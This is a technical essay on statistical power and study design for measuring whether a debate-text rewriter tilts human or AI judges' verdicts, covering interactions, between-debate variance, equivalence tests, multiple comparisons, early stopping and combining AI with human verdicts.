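A team may want to know whether the rewriter's tilt is larger in debates about immigration than in debates about arithmetic. This difference between two tilts is called an interaction.

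Estimating a single tilt from *N* verdicts means comparing two groups of *N*/2, which gives a standard error of 1/√*N*. Comparing two tilts divides the same verdicts into four groups of *N*/4. Each group's win rate has a variance of 1/*N*, so the difference between the tilts has a variance of 4/*N* and a standard error of 2/√*N*. Because the standard error doubles, detecting a difference between two tilts takes four times as many verdicts as detecting a single tilt of the same size. A five-point tilt takes 3,120 verdicts in total to detect, and a five-point difference between two tilts takes about 12,500.

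Interactions are often smaller than main effects, which makes them even harder to detect. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) assumes an interaction half the size of the main effect. A study with 80% power for the main effect then has only 10% power for the interaction, and the interaction estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large. The factor of 16 depends on the interaction being half the size of the main effect. If the rewriter tilted immigration debates by four points and arithmetic debates by none, the interaction would be four points, twice the average tilt, and both would need the same sample size.

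*Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* makes a related point about medical trials that test two treatments at once. It says a trial can't be designed both to evaluate the treatments efficiently and to measure their interaction satisfactorily, so researchers should choose the aim beforehand. The interaction Loi found between argument and source was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far easier to detect than one of two or three points.

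A team can sometimes avoid collecting the extra verdicts. Suppose it wants to know whether swapping the labels in the rewriter's input changes the tilt, while the judges see the same labels throughout. To calculate each tilt, the team would subtract the same win rate for the raw debates, so that rate cancels out when it compares the two tilts. It can therefore compare verdicts on the two rewritten versions directly, which takes no more verdicts than measuring one tilt.

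### Why judges cannot replace debates

The formulas so far give the number of verdicts, but a team also has to decide how many debates to spread them over. A rewriter may help A by 12 points in one debate and hurt A by 8 in the next, depending on what each side wrote. If the team uses only a few debates, it may happen to pick ones in which the rewriter helps A.

Suppose the tilt varies between debates with a standard deviation of *s*, and *m* judges read each version of each of *D* debates. The variance of the average tilt is approximately

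$$\frac{s^2}{D} + \frac{0.5}{Dm}$$

Adding judges reduces only the 0.5/(*Dm*) term. If *s* is 10 points and there are 50 debates, the variation between debates gives a standard error of 10/√50, or 1.4 points, even with unlimited judges. The minimum detectable effect is then 2.8 times that, about 4 points, and a true tilt of two points would reach significance at most 29% of the time.

Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, proved that in psychology experiments where the same participants respond to a fixed set of materials, such as photographs or sentences, power usually approaches a maximum below 100% as the number of participants grows. With few materials, that maximum may be low.

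The table shows what it takes to detect a two-point tilt when *s* is 10 points.

| Judges per version of each debate | Debates | Total verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 2,160 | 21,600 |
| 20 | 690 | 27,500 |
| 50 | 390 | 39,000 |
| Unlimited | 196 | Unlimited |

AI systems can generate debates cheaply, but human verdicts are expensive, so a team should usually use many debates with few judges each. Going from one judge per version to five cuts the number of debates needed by almost 80% and raises the number of verdicts by only 8%.

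No published study reports *s* for a rewriter in AI debate, so a team has to estimate it in a pilot. With 20 judges per version, chance alone gives the measured tilts of individual debates a standard deviation of √(0.5/20), or 15.8 points. If the tilts in the pilot have a standard deviation of 18.7 points, *s* is √(18.7² − 15.8²), about 10 points. A pilot of a dozen debates gives only a rough estimate, so it is sensible to plan for a somewhat larger *s*.

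The same limit applies to AI judges. Running one debate 13 times doesn't produce 13 independent pairs. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested AI models on 36 programming tasks, with 13 runs per task. Runs of the same task tended to give similar results, so the variance of the average was 2.4 to 12.4 times what independent runs would have given, depending on the model and the measure. In the worst case, 468 runs carried about as much information as 38 independent ones, barely more than the 36 tasks. For one model, a change in wording improved correctness by 27.6 points, but the minimum detectable effect was 34.9 points, so the study could neither establish nor rule out an effect that large.

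Repeated runs remove some noise. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one run per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Those figures imply that even unlimited runs would lower the minimum only to about 6.6%, because the variation between questions remains.

Debates on the same topic may also have similar tilts. If they do, 500 debates on ten topics give less information than 500 debates on 500 topics. With 50 debates per topic and a correlation of ρ between the tilts of debates on the same topic, the variance between debates grows by a factor of 1 + (50 − 1)ρ. At a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 3.45, so the 500 debates give as much information as about 145 debates on separate topics. Kotawala found an extreme case in a comparison of two language models on a test with 14 subjects. Detecting the gap between the models would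 take 432 questions if the questions were independent, but 13,621 after allowing for the subjects, because the gap came mainly from a few of them.

### What the detective debates could detect

Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective debates is the closest guide to what a human study of ordinary size can detect. It had 369 participants and found a shift with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. That interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error was 11.3/3.92, or 2.9 points, and the minimum detectable effect was about 8 points. Detecting a two-point shift would take (8/2)² = 16 times as many participants, or roughly 6,000.

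This figure is lower than the 19,600 verdicts in the first table because the two studies would measure different things. The shift in the detective debates is half the gap between debates with A altered and debates with B altered, so a two-point shift corresponds to a four-point gap. Tilt is the whole gap between raw and rewritten debates. A simple test for tilt with 369 judges would have a minimum detectable effect of nearly 15 points.

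The standard errors for the separate styles were 5.5 to 5.8 points, so the study could reliably detect only shifts of about 16 points or more. None of the four styles had a significant effect alone, but this is weak evidence that they don't work.

Even these figures are optimistic for debates in general. The researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling their judges while keeping the same four stories, so it accounts for variation between judges but not between stories. If the effect varied between stories with a standard deviation of 10 points, four stories would give a standard error of at least 5 points and a minimum detectable effect of at least 14 points.

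### Showing that a tilt is negligible

A team that finds no significant tilt can't conclude from that alone that its rewriter is neutral. Suppose it collected 400 verdicts per arm and measured a tilt of three points. The 90% interval runs from −2.8 to +8.8 points, so the result is compatible with both no tilt and a serious one.

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the tilt is at least as large as a chosen margin, rather than that there is no tilt. The team sets the margin in advance, for example at two points, and tries to show that the tilt lies between −2 and +2. It runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a tilt of +2 or more and the other against a tilt of −2 or less. Both tests succeed when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

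An interval from −1.5 to +1.2 would show that any tilt is smaller than two points. An interval from +0.4 to +1.6 would also show this, although that result is significantly different from zero. In that second case, the rewriter does favour A, but by less than the team decided to care about.

If the true tilt is zero, the study can fail at either end of the margin. To succeed 80% of the time, it can afford a 10% chance of failure at each end, which corresponds to 1.28 standard errors. Each one-sided test needs 1.645, so the number of verdicts per arm is

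$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2 \times 0.5}{\delta^2}$$

A two-point margin requires about 10,700 verdicts per arm. With paired AI verdicts, it requires about 2,140 pairs if the verdict changes in 10% of them. These numbers assume that debates are independent and that the tilt is the same in each. If the tilt varies between debates with a standard deviation (*s*) of 10 points, a human study would also need at least 214 debates.

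The test needs the fewest verdicts when the true tilt is exactly zero. If the true tilt is one point, it is only one point from the margin, and the number needed rises to about 31,000 verdicts per arm. A team that expects a slight tilt should allow for this when choosing the margin.

### Several topics and early stopping

A rewriter could be neutral on average but favour one side on abortion and the other on taxation. If a team tests ten topics separately and the rewriter has no tilt on any of them, there is still a 40% chance that at least one test comes out significant (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

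The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten topics, each test uses a level of 0.5% instead of 5% and needs a sample 1.7 times as large. Detecting a five-point tilt on any of the ten topics then takes about 2,650 verdicts per arm for each topic, or 53,000 in total. For 40 tests, Kotawala puts the required sample at 2.11 times its uncorrected size.

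Holm's method is a less strict version of the Bonferroni correction. It applies the full correction to the smallest *p*-value and weaker corrections to the others. In the detective debates, padding had the smallest *p*-value of the four styles, and the correction raised it from 0.052 to 0.21.

Most teams can't afford 53,000 human verdicts. They could make the average tilt across all topics the main test and use the results for single topics to decide what to investigate next. Paired AI verdicts are cheap enough for a wider search. Arcuschin and colleagues tested between 30 and 190 features for most models, which lowered the significance level for each feature to around 0.001. With 800 pairs, if the verdict changes in 20% of them, this stricter level raises the minimum detectable effect from 4.4 to 6.5 points.

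Checking the results repeatedly causes similar problems. If a team tests for significance after each fifth of its data and stops at the first positive result, it will falsely find a tilt in a neutral rewriter about 14% of the time, instead of 5%. Checking data quality along the way is harmless if nobody looks at the verdicts. Liu and colleagues paused after 20, 80 and 160 participants to catch data quality problems.

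A team can plan for the option of stopping a test early. Arcuschin and colleagues used a rule from clinical trials, the O'Brien–Fleming method, which requires very strong evidence at first and less later. For a single test at the 5% level, their formula requires a *p*-value below about 0.0001 to stop with a quarter of the data and 0.006 with half. They also abandoned a feature when its chance of reaching significance fell below 1%. Together, these rules saved about a third of the cost. Abandoning a test this way doesn't show that the rewriter is neutral.

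Some methods let researchers stop at any moment, without planning the checks. They suit a system that developers monitor continuously, but they need larger samples. In Kotawala's example, with about 12,000 questions, the required sample was 2.15 times as large as for a single test at the end.

### Graded ratings

Judges can rate from 0 to 100 how likely A is to be right, instead of only naming a winner. The ratings distinguish a verdict of 51 to 49 from one of 95 to 5, which would otherwise count the same.

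Röttger and colleagues collected about 100,000 ratings on each of 29 questions about paragraphs and their writers, enough to detect changes smaller than one point on a 100-point scale, even after a Bonferroni correction. For example, AI assistance made writers seem 0.8 points less open to changing their minds.

Their ratings of how confident writers seemed had a standard deviation of about 24 points for human-written text. If ratings follow a normal curve centred on 50, a two-point tilt in wins corresponds to a shift of only 1.2 points in the average rating. Detecting that shift takes about 6,200 ratings per arm, about a third fewer than the 9,800 verdicts needed to detect the tilt from wins. A two-point shift in the average rating would take only about 2,260 ratings per arm to detect, but it is a larger effect, moving about 3.3% of judges across the midpoint.

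Ratings can also change without affecting who wins. If rewriting makes weak arguments look respectable, judges may still favour the same side, but at 75 instead of 90. The average rating is the right outcome to measure if the rating is the training reward, but if only the winner counts, the team should also ask each judge for a verdict.

### Combining AI and human verdicts

AI judges can read thousands of debates, but their verdicts may differ systematically from people's. Prediction-powered inference corrects for such differences by combining a large set of AI predictions with a smaller set of human results. The correction for text scores described earlier, which used human ratings of 300 pairs, is a simple case. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues showed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that the method gives valid confidence intervals even when the predictions are poor.

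For each debate, let *h* be the tilt measured with human judges and *g* the tilt measured with AI judges. People read a random sample of the debates, and the AI judges read those and many more. The estimate, in the form given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), is

$$\hat{t} = \lambda\,\overline{g}_{\text{AI only}} + \left(\overline{h} - \lambda\,\overline{g}\right)_{\text{human sample}}$$

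The weight λ determines how much the AI verdicts count. At 0, the estimate is the human average, and at 1 it is the AI average with the full correction, as for the text scores. *PPI++* (2023) warns that the original method can give wider intervals than human results alone when the predictions are poor. It therefore chooses λ from the data, so that poor predictions get little weight.

AI verdicts on extra debates can reduce the uncertainty in the human estimate that comes from sampling too few debates, but not the uncertainty from random differences between human judges. Suppose 200 debates have 50 human judges per version, and *s* is 10 points. Sampling the debates and sampling the judges then contribute equally to the variance, and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 points. If AI judges also read thousands of extra debates, it would fall to 2.0 points if they predicted each debate's tilt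 perfectly, or to 2.4 if the correlation between AI and human tilts were 0.7.

If each version has only one human judge, the variation between debates makes up 2% of the variance, so even perfect AI predictions would save almost nothing. The method is therefore most useful to a team that has many judges but can show them only a limited number of debates.

AI judges can also help to choose which debates people read. Suppose AI verdicts change in 200 of 2,000 debates. It is tempting to show people only those 200, but people may change their verdicts in debates where the AI judges didn't. The team can instead show them all 200 and a random tenth of the other 1,800. If the human tilt is 12 points in the 200 debates and 0.5 points in the random tenth, the overall tilt is

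$$0.1 \times 12 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1.65$$

Reporting the 12 points as the rewriter's tilt would exaggerate it sevenfold, and assuming that the other debates had no tilt would give an estimate of 1.2 points. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) develops this idea with a method that sends an item to people more often when the AI is likely to be wrong about it, then weights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) extends such methods to studies that may stop early.

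### The smallest tilt that matters

All these calculations start from the smallest tilt that a team wants to detect or rule out. In *Power to the People*, a tutorial on power analysis, Bartlett and Charles note that researchers often give no justification for this number. Neither the budget nor the effect found in a pilot is a good basis for choosing it. A small pilot can easily overestimate the effect, which would make the main study too small. A pilot is more useful for estimating *s* and the share of verdicts that change.

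When a team uses verdicts to train the debaters, it should compare the tilt with the advantage that honest arguments have over misleading ones. In the earlier example, that advantage was only two points, so a three-point tilt was enough to reverse the direction of training. The team can measure this advantage on questions with known answers and set its margin well below it. If honest arguments win by 20 points, a two-point tilt will rarely change which strategy training favours. Debaters may also learn to write in ways that the rewriter improves, so the margin should leave room for the tilt to grow, and the team should repeat the test during training.

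The number of people affected matters more when single verdicts settle real decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that a three-point effect influences about 30 decisions in every 1,000 applications. A team might accept that for low-stakes questions but not for decisions about loans or medical treatment.

A tilt of two points can matter even when another bias is much larger. In the detective debates, judges' accuracy differed by 21.5 points depending on which side spoke first, but a team can balance speaking order by having each side go first in half the debates. That method doesn't work for a tilt towards one kind of conclusion.

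At the rates Liu and colleagues paid, 19,600 human verdicts would cost roughly $90,000 before platform fees. A large developer could afford this for a rewriter it plans to use in training, though probably not for every new version. Smaller teams may have to use enough human judges to detect only a five-point tilt, which would cost about $15,000, and look for smaller tilts with paired AI verdicts. They should report the minimum detectable effect with their result, so that readers know which tilts the study could have missed.
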